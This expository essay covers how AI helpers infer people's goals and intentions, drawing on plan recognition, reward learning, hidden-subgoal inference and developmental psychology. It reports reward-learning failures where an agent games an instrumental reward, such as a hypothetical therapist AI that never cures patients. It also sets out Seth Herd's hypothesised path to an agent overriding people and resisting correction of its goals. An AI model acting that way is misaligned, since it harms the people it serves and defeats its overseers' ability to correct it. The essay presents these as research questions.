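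A robot that infers goals can go wrong if it takes "intentional" to mean "wanted". Suppose Mara opens the kitchen window and the cold air makes the baby ill. A fine-tuned model might rate her chilling of the kitchen as more intentional than if the cold had only kept some milk fresh, even though her reasons for opening the window were the same. The robot would do better to ask the model whether she would still have opened the window if the kitchen had been about to get cold anyway.

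## Working out which larger goal an action served

The robot has now inferred that Mara opened the window to clear the smoke. If it has inferred only this subgoal, it could achieve it in a way that harms her. The kitchen is getting cold, so the robot considers shutting the window and running the extractor fan, which would clear the smoke just as well. But the fan is noisy and would wake the baby, which Mara was trying to avoid.

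Knowing only the larger goal can be just as bad. A robot that knew only that she wanted the alarm silent might shut the window and take out the alarm's battery.

| What the robot does | Smoke clears | Alarm stays silent | Baby stays asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the window open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shuts it and runs the fan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shuts it and removes the battery | No | Yes | Yes, in a smoky house |

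Leaving the window open serves all three goals, so a robot needs to know which of them Mara cares about only when it considers doing something else.

### Plan recognition

Plan recognition is the problem of working out someone's goals and plans from some of their actions. Henry Kautz and James Allen's *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986) shaped much of the later work on it. Their observer has a library of plans, which lists the steps of each plan and the larger plans that it can be part of. A tiny library for Mara's kitchen might contain:

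- Let the smoke out: open the window or run the fan.
- Keep the alarm silent: let the smoke out, and flap a towel under the alarm.
- Freshen the room: open the window, and light a scented candle.

When Mara opens the window, the robot looks up every plan that includes this step, then every larger plan that includes one of those, and continues until there are no larger plans. She could be keeping the alarm silent or freshening the room. If she then flaps a towel under the alarm, the robot looks for the smallest set of plans that explains both actions. That set contains only keeping the alarm silent, because freshening the room doesn't explain the towel.

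Preferring fewer plans limits the number of explanations. Kautz criticises an earlier approach, reasoning backwards from "this plan includes this action" to "this action may mean this plan", because it produces a vast number of possible plans. But the preference for fewer plans only works if the plan library is complete.

Counting plans also doesn't show which of two equally simple explanations is more probable, so later researchers added probabilities. In one influential approach, the observer assumes that a person starts with certain goals, chooses a method for each, and then repeatedly picks a next step from those whose earlier steps are done. The observer multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get the probability of each explanation, then adds the probabilities of explanations that share a goal. If Mara could easily light the candle but never does, it becomes less probable that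 she is trying to freshen the room. This approach can also handle someone else stepping in partway through a plan, as a household robot often would.

The amount of computation depends on the plan library. In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, Geib analyses it by counting the explanations a complete algorithm would have to consider. Opening a window is a step in many plans, so if the robot has seen only that action, it has many possible plans to consider.

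### Recognising plans without a library

No one writing a library of plans could list every way of using a kitchen. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of what each action does, a list of possible goals, and a planner that works out plans as needed. The first version of the method kept a goal only if one of the best plans for it included the observed actions, so one unnecessary step could rule out every goal on the list.

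Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) removes this restriction. For each goal, the observer runs the planner twice, to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost is:

Δ = cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations − cost of the cheapest plan that does not

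The likelihood of the observations is then:

P(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

As in the softmax rule, β sets how strongly people prefer more efficient plans. The likelihood is below one half if the observed actions are a detour on the way to the goal (Δ is positive), and above one half if avoiding them would be the detour (Δ is negative). If every plan for the goal includes them, the likelihood is 1.

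Suppose the robot saw Mara walk past the fan switch to open the window. It wants to know whether she cared only about clear air or also about quiet. Running the fan costs her 2 units of effort, opening the window costs 3, and driving the smoke out of the back door with a towel costs 5. With these invented costs and β = 1:

| Mara's goal | Cheapest plan with the window | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood |
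|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 3 | 2 (fan) | 1 | 0.27 |
| Clear air and quiet | 3 | 5 (towel) | −2 | 0.88 |

If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she wanted quiet is now 0.77. The robot has learned something about her larger goal from the easier option she passed up.

In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six places. After six steps, continuing to place A would make the whole route about 11.2 units long, while the shortest route that avoids those steps is about 8.1 units. For place C, the difference is only about 0.8, so C is more probable than A. The agent eventually reaches place E by a roundabout route that the 2009 version could not have explained with any of the six goals.

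They also tested the method on six sets of problems, including a kitchen with three possible goals. With an exact planner and only a tenth of the actions visible, the true goal was the most probable, or tied for most probable, in 88% of the kitchen problems. This rose to 100% when at least half of the actions were visible. But even when the observer saw every action, an average of 1.47 of the three goals ranked first, so seeing everything someone does may still leave two goals equally probable.

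The method assumes that actions have predictable results and that both the person and the observer know the starting situation. It also compares only the most efficient plan that fits the observations with the most efficient plan that doesn't. If four equally efficient plans would achieve a goal and only one fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, though it should be closer to one quarter. Like other forms of inverse planning, the method needs a list of possible goals to start from.

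### From a subgoal to its parent

Suppose the robot is sure that Mara wanted the smoke out, and is considering two parent goals, a silent alarm (prior 0.4) and breathable air (prior 0.6). It then finds a towel on the floor under the alarm. People who are worried about the alarm often flap a towel at it, so the probability of finding one there is 0.6 if she wanted silence, but 0.05 if she wanted breathable air. These numbers are invented too.

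| Parent goal | Prior | Likelihood of the towel | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent alarm | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Breathable air | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The robot couldn't have worked out Mara's larger goal just from seeing her open the window, because she would have opened it for either reason. It needed a second piece of evidence that was much more likely if she had one goal than if she had the other.

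The table assumes that she had only one reason, though people often have several. Say the priors are 0.3 for silence alone, 0.5 for air alone and 0.2 for both, and that the towel is as likely with both reasons as with silence alone. The posteriors are then 0.55, 0.08 and 0.37, so there is a 92% chance that she wanted silence and a 45% chance that she wanted cleaner air. A robot that relied on the table might judge it fairly safe to remove the battery, but doing so would have a nearly even chance of leaving her in smoke that she wanted gone.

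It is harder to infer why the alarm mattered to Mara, because she would open the same window and flap the same towel whether the reason was the baby, the neighbours or her headache. The evidence that separates these reasons mostly comes from other occasions, such as nights when the baby is away, and there may not be many of them.

Uncertainty also accumulates with each step in the explanation. The robot might be 90% sure that Mara wanted the smoke out. If she did, it might be 89% sure that she wanted this because of the alarm, and if that is also true, 80% sure that the alarm mattered to her because of the baby. It can then be only about 64% sure of the whole explanation. It can still be more than 64% sure that she was acting for the baby, because she may have been protecting the baby's sleep in some other way.

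Nothing Mara does shows where the chain of goals ends. She may want the baby asleep as an end in itself, or so she can finish some work, which she may want to do to keep her job. Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions stops when a person says what is desirable about the thing they want, but a robot that only watches never gets that answer.

### Telling an end from a means

Someone who wants one thing only as a means to another should lose interest in the first once they have the second, so an AI can apply the counterfactual test to a single link in the chain. Suppose Mara's alarm has a button that silences it for ten minutes. If she presses the button and leaves the window shut, she probably wanted to clear the smoke only to keep the alarm quiet. If she presses it and opens the window anyway, she probably wanted clean air as well.

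Her willingness to accept a substitute is evidence too. Someone who only wants silence should be about as happy with the button as with the window.

Habit and mistaken beliefs can mislead the robot here too, and the comparison covers only one link between goals. Even if it shows that she wanted the smoke out to get silence, the robot still doesn't know whether she wanted silence for its own sake.

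An AI usually can't tell from a single choice which larger goal it served. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. Offering her a healthier ice cream would be a good test, since her health would no longer be a reason to refuse.

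### What happens when an AI treats a means as an end

An AI that learns what people want usually stores the result as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Marklund and colleagues studied what happens when some of that number reflects what the situation leads to. They call a goal terminal if the person wants it for its own sake and instrumental if they want it as a means. Apart from a change of scale, they describe the mistaken reward as:

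learned reward = (1 − w) × r + w × V

- r is the true reward, which counts only what the person wants for its own sake.
- V is the value of the situation, meaning how much reward the person can expect from there on, compared with the long-run average, if everything goes as well as possible.
- w is the degree of confusion, which is more than 0 and at most 1.

The main example has three situations. The agent starts in a common one worth 0. From there it can try to reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 for each step it spends there. From the stepping stone it can go on to the goal, which is worth a lot but sends it back to the start.

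Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the start has a 1% chance of success. Now suppose the learned reward is right about the start and the goal but gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. The averages per step are:

| What the agent does | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going for the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect similar problems wherever people can rarely return to what they really want but can easily stay at a step on the way.

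The confusion can come from the way AI systems learn from people's choices. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the AI assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also think about what would happen after the clip ends. In chess, a player may prefer the clip in which they capture the opponent's queen, but only because the capture helps them win. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that chess is unusual because everyone knows how to write down the true reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Nobody knows how to write down the true reward for tasks in a kitchen.

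Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do take the future into account and each clip shows a single step, the common method learns V instead of r, even with unlimited data. In their three-situation example, the agent then gets stuck on the stepping stone, even if the goal is worth only slightly more than the penalty for reaching it.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a remedy. Their AI assumes that people score a clip by adding the reward in it to the value they expect after it ends:

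score = reward during the clip + V(final situation)

The AI learns r and V separately, and V may reflect false beliefs. For example, a person watching a robot look for treasure may prefer that it move left, away from the treasure, because they wrongly think the left edge of the map connects to the right. An AI that assumed the person understood the map could conclude that they like the left edge. With the new score, the AI can instead attribute the choice to the person's belief about where the left edge leads. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's goals if a reward function can express their preferences and they judge every clip by one consistent picture of the future, which real people may not do.

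Some evidence of the problem comes from outside the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function trained on human feedback. A player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might keep asking for one-minute efforts and never cure anyone, because a cured patient would stop coming.

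The therapist is hypothetical, and the agent was playing a game. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-situation example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. Still, a household robot that valued clearing smoke for its own sake would have a reason to burn the toast, because that would give it more smoke to clear.

### Goals that people leave unsaid

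Mara might instead have told the robot, "Get rid of the smoke." If she believed the window was the only way to do that, she wouldn't have thought to add "quietly", because people leave out the parts of a plan that they think can't go any other way.

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) use this idea to find hidden subgoals. They imagine a tourist who asks an AI for a route to an art museum. The tourist assumes that any route crosses the river and passes through the city centre, and is looking forward to seeing both. The AI knows about the metro and plans a route that misses both.

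Crossing the river is a bottleneck state in the tourist's picture of the city, meaning that every route they believe possible goes through it. The AI may not know exactly what the tourist believes, so it considers a range of possible pictures. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the bottleneck states in each picture. To test a state, it sets a penalty for passing through that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still comes out ahead, there is a way round, so the state isn't a bottleneck.
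2. It works out which of these states it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit all of them, it does so without asking anything.
3. If it can't, it asks the person about states that it has no way of reaching, and then about the others until it either has a plan that achieves every hidden subgoal or knows that none exists.

It has to ask because a bottleneck may be something the person merely puts up with. Mara believes she can't clear the smoke without letting in the cold, so the cold kitchen is also a bottleneck, but she would gladly avoid it.

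Tulli and colleagues released this work as a preprint in January 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026 with the same title, authors and basic method. The preprint lists only simulated tests among its contributions, and the published paper adds a study with people.

In simulated mazes with 64 squares, a robot using the method asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a layout with four rooms, both robots asked 3.2. The computation took more than five minutes even for these small grids, so it would need to be much faster to work in a house.

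In the study, 54 people compared a robot that asked one well-chosen question with a robot that asked about everything, which took 22 questions in a tour-guide task and 5 in an office task. About 69% said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question. This shows that people dislike long questionnaires, but not that a single question reveals what they want. The method also assumes that people answer correctly, but only 68% of the participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task. Tulli and colleagues take the mismatches as evidence that people's assumptions differ from the robot's. That is plausible, but the mismatches also suggest that a robot can't treat every answer as final.

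Language models could ask such questions in ordinary conversation. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether asking helps the models find hidden goals. They generated 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or operating rovers, and removed part of each goal from the robot's instructions. They gave the models what remained and the plan that a person with mistaken beliefs expected the robot to follow, then had them name the complete goal.

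None of the models asked a question unprompted, though the prompt told them to give an answer, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave in conversation. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden parts in the rover problems. Gemma-4-26B found only 30% in a set of satellite problems. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, and had another language model answer as the person, the share of problems with a completely correct answer changed as follows:

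| Model and task | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | 52% | 37% |

Asking made Qwen worse at the rover problems, partly because Qwen started adding goals that the person didn't have. Across all the tasks, the share of its answers with an invented goal rose from 11% to 36%. The simulated person may have contributed to this, since it sometimes gave false information. At other times it listed the whole goal, so Gemma's improvement may not reflect much reasoning about what the person wanted. These models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

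### How far up a helper should look

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning. In narrow value learning, an AI learns a person's current subgoals and instrumental preferences, such as wanting to fix a bug without introducing new ones. In ambitious value learning, it tries to learn what the person ultimately wants, well enough to pursue it independently.

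Narrow learning has clear advantages for a household robot because most of the evidence is in the room, mistakes tend to be small, and Mara can correct them. Ambitious learning requires the robot to find the final goal in a chain of goals that may have no visible end, and to separate what Mara values from her mistakes about how to get it. The robot doesn't need to do this to decide about a window, though an AI that had to act for years without anyone checking on it might.

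The fan example shows that learning can also be too narrow. "Clear the smoke without waking the baby" is still a modest, short-term goal, but the robot has to look two levels above the smoke to find it. A sensible rule would be to keep considering higher goals until none of the remaining possibilities would change what the robot should do. Whether Mara wants the baby asleep for its own sake or so that she can work makes no difference to what the robot should do with the window. Her reason might matter if the baby woke up anyway and the robot had to choose between calling her and trying to settle the baby itself.

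The robot should also remember that it has learned a subgoal. If it stores "Mara wants the kitchen window open after cooking" as something she values for its own sake, it makes the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe, and it may keep opening the window after she has replaced the alarm.

### When an AI looks for the parent of its own goals

Looking for the goal behind a request seems like a plain improvement in a helper. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in 2025 that it could also lead a capable AI to question why it helps anyone. His argument concerns future agents, built on language models, that work on long tasks and remember some of their conclusions. It goes roughly like this:

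1. Such an agent splits a task into subgoals. When it finishes one, it has to recall what the subgoal was for, so it gets used to moving from subgoals to their parents.
2. The user's request is also a subgoal of something. If the agent doesn't know what, it may be doing the wrong thing, so it has a good reason to find out.
3. Only a label marks the request as the place to stop. An agent that asks why it follows requests at all is now asking about its own top-level goals, which its training has set but never clearly stated.
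4. Its answer is hard to predict. It might conclude that it should help people as its developers intended. It might also conclude that preventing harm matters most and justifies forcing people to be safe.

The agent could reach a bad conclusion even if it had behaved well until then. It might imagine situations far from anything in its training, such as being in charge of the world, and apply its goals to them in ways that nobody had tested. If it also decided to protect its new interpretation of those goals from later changes, the mistake would be harder to correct.

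Herd himself lists several reasons why this may not happen. Developers train these systems to follow users' goals and to behave ethically, and a system that cares about people may still care about them after thinking it over. An AI may also decide that it has no reason to question its goals, or that it isn't the kind of thing that has a top-level goal. Safeguards might also catch such reasoning before it does harm. Herd presents the argument as a risk to investigate and doesn't claim to know how an AI's reasoning would turn out.

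The third step is the most open to doubt. A robot can work out all of Mara's reasons for wanting the smoke out, including her alarm and her baby, without asking why it does what she wants. Similarly, a good waiter can work out why a customer wants a quiet table without asking himself why he waits tables. Herd would presumably reply that general reasoning would extend to the robot's own reasons, especially if the robot has learned to check whether its work has a point.

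Experiments could help settle this, but by September 2025 Herd had found none that tested it directly. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether language models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the larger goal it served. The study did not examine what happens when a model gets back to its highest-level goal.

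## What an intention model adds to an attributed goal

A robot that is good at inferring goals can still misread Mara when she is wrong about the facts. Suppose the smoke alarm's battery is dead. The robot knows this because the alarm's light is out, but Mara hasn't noticed. She burns the pan, opens the window to keep the alarm silent, and sits down again.

If the robot attributes only a goal to her, it has to judge her behaviour against the kitchen as it really is. The alarm's battery is dead, so it will stay silent whatever she does. Opening the window only cools the room, so wanting to keep the alarm silent looks like a poor explanation for it. An intention model also represents her belief that the alarm was about to go off. Given that belief, opening the window was a sensible way to keep it silent.

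The difference is large with the values used earlier for Mara's choice, which were 10 for silence, −2 for the cold and −1 for getting up. With a dead battery, staying seated is really worth 10 and opening the window 7, so the softmax rule with β = 1 gives a probability of only 0.047 that she opens it. If she thinks the battery works, she expects staying seated to be worth 0 and opening the window 7, and the probability is above 0.99.

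Suppose the robot at first thinks she is equally likely to want silence or fresh air, and expects someone who wants fresh air to open the window 60% of the time. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that she believes the battery works. These numbers are invented.

| What the robot judges her action by | Likelihood if she wanted silence | Likelihood if she wanted fresh air | Posterior for silence |
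|---|---|---|---|
| The real battery | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Her probable beliefs | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Her action is also evidence about her beliefs. If she wanted silence, the probability that she thinks the battery works rises from 0.9 to more than 0.99. The robot now has a good reason to mention the battery, since she presumably wants the alarm silent tonight, not broken.

The opposite failure is to know what someone means to do but not why. Suppose Mara says she is going to open the window, then finds it stuck. The robot can help her push, but it doesn't know whether to suggest opening the back door instead, which would help if she wants to let smoke out but not if she wants to call to a neighbour in the street. It also can't tell when pushing has become pointless.

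The table compares three models on an evening when Mara has burnt the pan and wants the alarm silent. The battery works unless otherwise noted.

| What changes | Goal only, judged by the real kitchen | Intention only, to open the window | Intention, beliefs and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is dead and Mara doesn't know | She leaves the window shut | She opens it | She opens it |
| The battery is dead and someone tells her | She leaves it shut | She opens it | She leaves it shut |
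| The battery works but she thinks it is dead | She opens it | She opens it | She leaves it shut |
| The window is stuck | She uses the back door | She keeps trying the window | She uses the back door, if she thinks it will help |
| The smoke clears | No prediction | No prediction | She comes back to shut the window, as she planned |

The goal-only model does as well as the full one when Mara is right about the kitchen and nothing depends on her later plans, which is probably most of the time.

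### Attributing goals without reading minds

Some psychologists think that babies start with something like the goal-only model. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the idea with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of the chicken's mind. An observer could give the first answer without having any concept of a mind.

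Csibra and Gergely call this outcome-based way of explaining actions the teleological stance. Under this stance, an outcome explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it within physical constraints, such as walls. The action, outcome and constraints are all facts about the world as the observer sees it, so the stance fails when someone acts on a false belief, as Mara does.

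Csibra and Gergely solve this by applying the same principle to an imaginary situation. The observer finds a situation in which the action would make sense, here a kitchen with a working alarm, and attributes it to the person as a belief. The observer likewise attributes the outcome to the person as a desire. Csibra and Gergely compare this with the invention of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of any real number. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) argues that the principle of rational action is identical in both stances.

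Attributing beliefs also gives an observer new ways to influence people. With the teleological stance, the robot could only stop Mara from opening the window by changing the kitchen, for example by blocking her way. If it can represent her belief, it can instead tell her that the battery is dead.

Csibra and Gergely add that the simpler stance takes less computation and is good enough whenever beliefs match reality, so part of growing up is learning when to switch to modelling beliefs. A robot could also switch, and it would do better to model beliefs when the person may not know a relevant fact than to wait for behaviour that makes no sense without them. A robot that waited would miss cases like the dead battery, where wanting fresh air explains the open window well enough that the robot has no reason to look further.

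There are also halfway positions. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask how an observer could keep track of beliefs without representing them as beliefs. They compare this with someone who has no concept of toxins but avoids food that smells bad, and so usually avoids poisoning. Their substitute for belief is registration, a relation between a person, an object and a place. A person registers an object wherever they last encountered it, and they encounter it when it is near enough, well lit and not hidden behind anything. The observer needs four rules:

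1. Bodily movements form units that are directed at goals. A goal here is the function of the movements, meaning that movements of this kind have brought it about before and occur now partly for that reason.
2. A person can't act on an object that they have never encountered.
3. They succeed only if they register the object where it really is.
4. If they register it in the wrong place, they will act as if it were there.

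None of these is strictly true, but an observer who relied on them would often be right. Butterfill and Apperly also allow registration to cover properties other than location, so the robot could store the state each thing in the house was in when Mara last saw it. If she last looked at the alarm on Tuesday and the battery died on Wednesday, the robot's record of what she saw still lists the alarm as working, and the robot correctly predicts that she will open the window.

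The shortcut fails when someone doesn't realise that two things are the same. Suppose Mara's landlord writes to her that the alarm with a certain serial number is broken, and she doesn't know it's the one in her kitchen. A record that ties her information to the object would wrongly imply that she knows her kitchen alarm is broken. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, cite some evidence of this limit in people. The quick eye movements of three-year-olds and adults reflected another person's mistake about whether an object existed, but not a mistake about which object it was. They acknowledge that few studies have looked at this.

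In the same paper, Butterfill and Apperly suggest how an observer might identify goals with little effort. When people watch someone reach for a cup, their own motor system does some of the planning it would do for the same movement. This generates expectations about what comes next, and if those turn out wrong, the guess about the goal gets weaker. The method needs adjusting when the other person is mistaken. If Ayesha looks for chocolate behind a red screen when it is behind a green one, an observer who ignores her mistake will conclude that she doesn't want chocolate. Butterfill and Apperly therefore suggest planning from where she registers the chocolate. It is less clear whether the method would suit a robot, since a machine with wheels and a gripper may have no movement of its own that resembles Mara's.

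Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, questions whether identifying a goal always requires reasoning. Three-month-old babies adjust their posture within about a tenth of a second of an adult starting to pick them up, roughly as fast as people recognise a speech sound. Adults can tell from the speed of a wrist and the opening of a hand whether someone will eat an object, throw it or give it away, often without knowing that they are using these cues. Clarke takes this as a sign that some goal attribution works more like perception than reasoning. He cautions that the babies may be responding to a movement and not to its goal, and that nobody has formally tested whether adults could become aware of the cues.

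An AI could learn similar cues from video. They might help it tell, before Mara's hand arrives, that she is reaching for the latch and not the plant beside it. They would help much less in working out why, because she could reach in the same way to clear smoke or to free a wasp.

### Beliefs, desires and commitments

Dennett's intentional stance requires more of the observer, who treats a person as a rational agent, works out the person's beliefs and desires, and predicts that the person will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. The observer can also reason backwards from a past action to the beliefs and desires that explain it. The attribution is good if it makes the behaviour predictable, and Dennett doesn't require each belief to be a separate item in the brain.

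The stance can deal with the dead battery, but its predictions have endless exceptions. As Clarke points out, someone who wants biscuits and believes there are some in the tin will open it only if nothing else stops them, and no observer can list everything that might.

Beliefs and desires also leave out something that Bratman considers essential to intention. Suppose the window and the back door would clear the smoke equally well. Mara wants clear air and knows that both would work, which gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Once she decides on the window, she has settled the question, and in Bratman's account that changes her later thinking in three ways:

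- She is committed to the window. She doesn't weigh up the options again at every step, and will normally carry on unless something important changes.
- The decision poses a new problem, which is how to carry it out. If the window is locked, she now has to find the key.
- It rules out options that don't fit. If she intends to shut the window in ten minutes, she won't get into the bath now.

People need commitments like these because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate their plans with their own later actions and with other people. Observers can use these commitments to predict what someone will do. When Mara is halfway across the kitchen and the door is slightly nearer than the window, a robot that represents only her beliefs and desires has no reason to favour either exit. A robot that represents her intention expects her to continue to the window. If she starts going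 through a drawer, it may guess that she is looking for the key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner includes some of this commitment, because it pairs each possible goal with a partial plan and keeps that plan until it runs out or fails. But it is hard to decide how much commitment to expect. If the robot assumes too little, it will expect Mara to switch plans whenever another looks slightly better, and if it assumes too much, it will still be looking for the key after she has given up on the window.

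### What infants and chimpanzees seem to understand

Psychologists' tests of whether infants attribute goals show how hard it is to distinguish an observer who models minds from one who models only goals. Researchers who now give AI systems similar tests face the same difficulty.

The best-known experiment is the psychologist Amanda Woodward's, from 1998. Researchers usually show babies a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left, and then swap the toys' positions. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that Woodward's 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to the new place for the original toy. Researchers take longer looking as a sign that something was unexpected.

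Many laboratories have since found the same effect, and *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* describes the standard interpretation that infants encode the goal of the action. But infants don't have to think about the person's mind to do this. Butterfill and Apperly show that a simple rule would produce the same result. Each time the person picks the bear when she could have picked the ball, the rule assigns a higher probability to her picking the bear again.

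In Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues' *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), infants watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. When the experimenters took the rectangle away, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. The researchers concluded that infants can take the intentional stance. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely argued that the teleological stance was enough to explain the same results, because the infants needed to represent only the obstacle and the goal. They admitted that their experiments couldn't rule out the intentional stance.

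In Meltzoff's study, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to complete actions, then completed the actions themselves. Although they had not seen the actions completed, they needed only to work out the adult's goal, because the adult had no false beliefs for them to represent.

In 2004, Josep Call and colleagues compared how chimpanzees reacted when a person wouldn't give them food and when he couldn't, for example because he kept dropping it. The chimpanzees got no food either way, but they made more fuss and left sooner when he was unwilling. In 2005, Tanya Behne and colleagues found that infants from 9 months were more impatient with an adult who was withholding a toy than with one who was trying to hand it over, while 6-month-olds showed no such difference. The older infants and the chimpanzees were clearly responding to more than the result. However, giving and withholding are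 different goals, so these experiments don't show that either group represented a plan or a belief.

A 2001 experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food and could see whether a dominant rival was watching too. It went for the food more often if the rival hadn't seen the food being hidden, or had seen that but missed a later move to a new place. Butterfill and Apperly explain both results with registration. The low-ranking chimpanzee only has to expect that a rival that missed the move will fail to get the food. It doesn't have to predict that the rival will go to the old hiding place, which would be better evidence that it represents a false belief.

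Infants have appeared to pass that harder test. In one experiment, they watched an adult see a piece of melon go into a box, then saw the melon move to another box while the adult was away. Their looking times suggested that they expected the adult to reach into the original box. But researchers have since reported many failures to reproduce this kind of result with toddlers, and some with adults.

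Larger studies have made the picture less certain:

- Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tested where infants looked before an action was finished. In a set of five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, and in a second study that included 11-month-olds, the infants expected a hand or an animated character to follow its earlier path instead of going to the same object in its new place.
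- *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports a study in many laboratories. In pilot tests, both toddlers and adults anticipated actions from an agent's goal. In the main study, the gaze of 703 adults differed depending on whether the agent knew or didn't know something, but the gaze of 521 toddlers did not.
- *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) found evidence against a preference for helpers in a well-known test that involves climbing a hill. Infants might still understand what the climber is trying to do without preferring whoever helps.

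Ganglmayer and colleagues tried to replicate a 2012 study of anticipation, not Woodward's 1998 experiment. Looking longer at a surprising event and predicting an event are different abilities, and *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that measures of the two can disagree. The 1998 finding is therefore still well supported, but it is weaker evidence that infants use goals to predict actions as they happen.

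Evidence also suggests that toddlers consider mistaken beliefs when they judge people. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers judged an agent by what it intended, even when a false belief about where a toy was had prevented a good outcome. The paper mentions a short story in which a husband sells his watch to buy combs for his wife, unaware that she has cut off and sold her hair, and adults still think he is generous. Many results in this field have failed to replicate, so a large replication of this one would be worthwhile.

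There is fairly good evidence that infants attribute goals, but it is much more doubtful that they represent beliefs. An AI that passes a test like Woodward's has therefore shown only that it can attribute goals. To find out whether it models beliefs, researchers need cases like the dead battery, where the two kinds of model predict different actions.

### Modelling a belief by holding another instance of it

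The AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests that people model each other's beliefs differently from how they model objects. Someone predicting where a tree will fall represents its shape and weight, but nothing in their mind does what weight does in the tree. To represent Mara's belief that the alarm works, they can hold the proposition "the alarm works" themselves and let it play the same role in their thinking as it does in hers. He calls this gemini modelling, a name that refers to twins, not to Google's AI models.

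His example is Alice, who usually has cereal for breakfast. One morning she ignores the cupboard until she notices unripe bananas on the counter, and then she fetches a bowl. Her behavior makes sense if she first thought "we're out of cereal" and then, on seeing the bananas, "someone has been shopping".

A twin of a belief has to be part of a mind that can use it, just as a copy of a car engine has to be in a car to do everything the original does. A sentence in a database is a twin of Mara's belief only if the system can draw conclusions from it, check it against other beliefs and use it to guide action.

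An AI that is very unlike a person might manage this with simple factual beliefs, because logic and evidence limit what any mind that reasons well would conclude from "the alarm works", such as that it will sound if there is smoke and that there is no need to buy a battery. Aims are probably harder. Mara's wish for the baby to sleep is connected to love, tiredness and memories of last night. A robot could plan around the baby's sleep without anything like these, and its copy of her aim might lead it to act differently than she would in a situation nobody had foreseen. Benson-Tilsen considers automated theorem provers a grey area, since they can work out what a proposition implies but don't care about anything that the proposition could help them achieve. Language models have learned far more about how beliefs and aims lead people to act, but it is an open question whether beliefs and aims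 play the same role inside the model.

We could look for a twin by asking the robot about consequences that no one had programmed. A robot with the entry "Mara: battery OK" can predict the window. A robot with a twin of her belief should also expect her to walk past the batteries in a shop, and to be puzzled if the alarm stays silent while the toast burns. This test wouldn't be conclusive, because a detailed enough ordinary model could give the same answers. Benson-Tilsen's essay proposes a concept rather than an experiment, and he accepts that better models would blur the distinction.

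A robot that holds its own copy of someone's belief also has to reason from "the alarm works" without forgetting that the battery is dead. Mistaking another person's aim for its own would be more serious than making the same mistake with a belief. If somebody in the house wanted to hurt Mara, the robot would need to understand that aim without adopting it.

### Predicting people from scripts

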